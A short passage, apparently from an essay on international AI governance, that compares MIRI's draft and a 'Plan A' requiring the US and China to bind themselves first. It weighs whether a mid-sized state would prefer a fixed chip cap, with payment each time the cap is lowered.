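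MIRI's draft and Plan A both need the United States and China to bind themselves first. A cap or a threat could apply to one mid-sized state while the great powers continued developing AI, although their progress would force the cap down faster if the limit were fixed. The government in the example would probably prefer the cap, since it would know in advance how many chips it could own without risking an attack. It could also ask for payment each time the cap fell, which would give the great powers a reason to keep their own methods from leaking.
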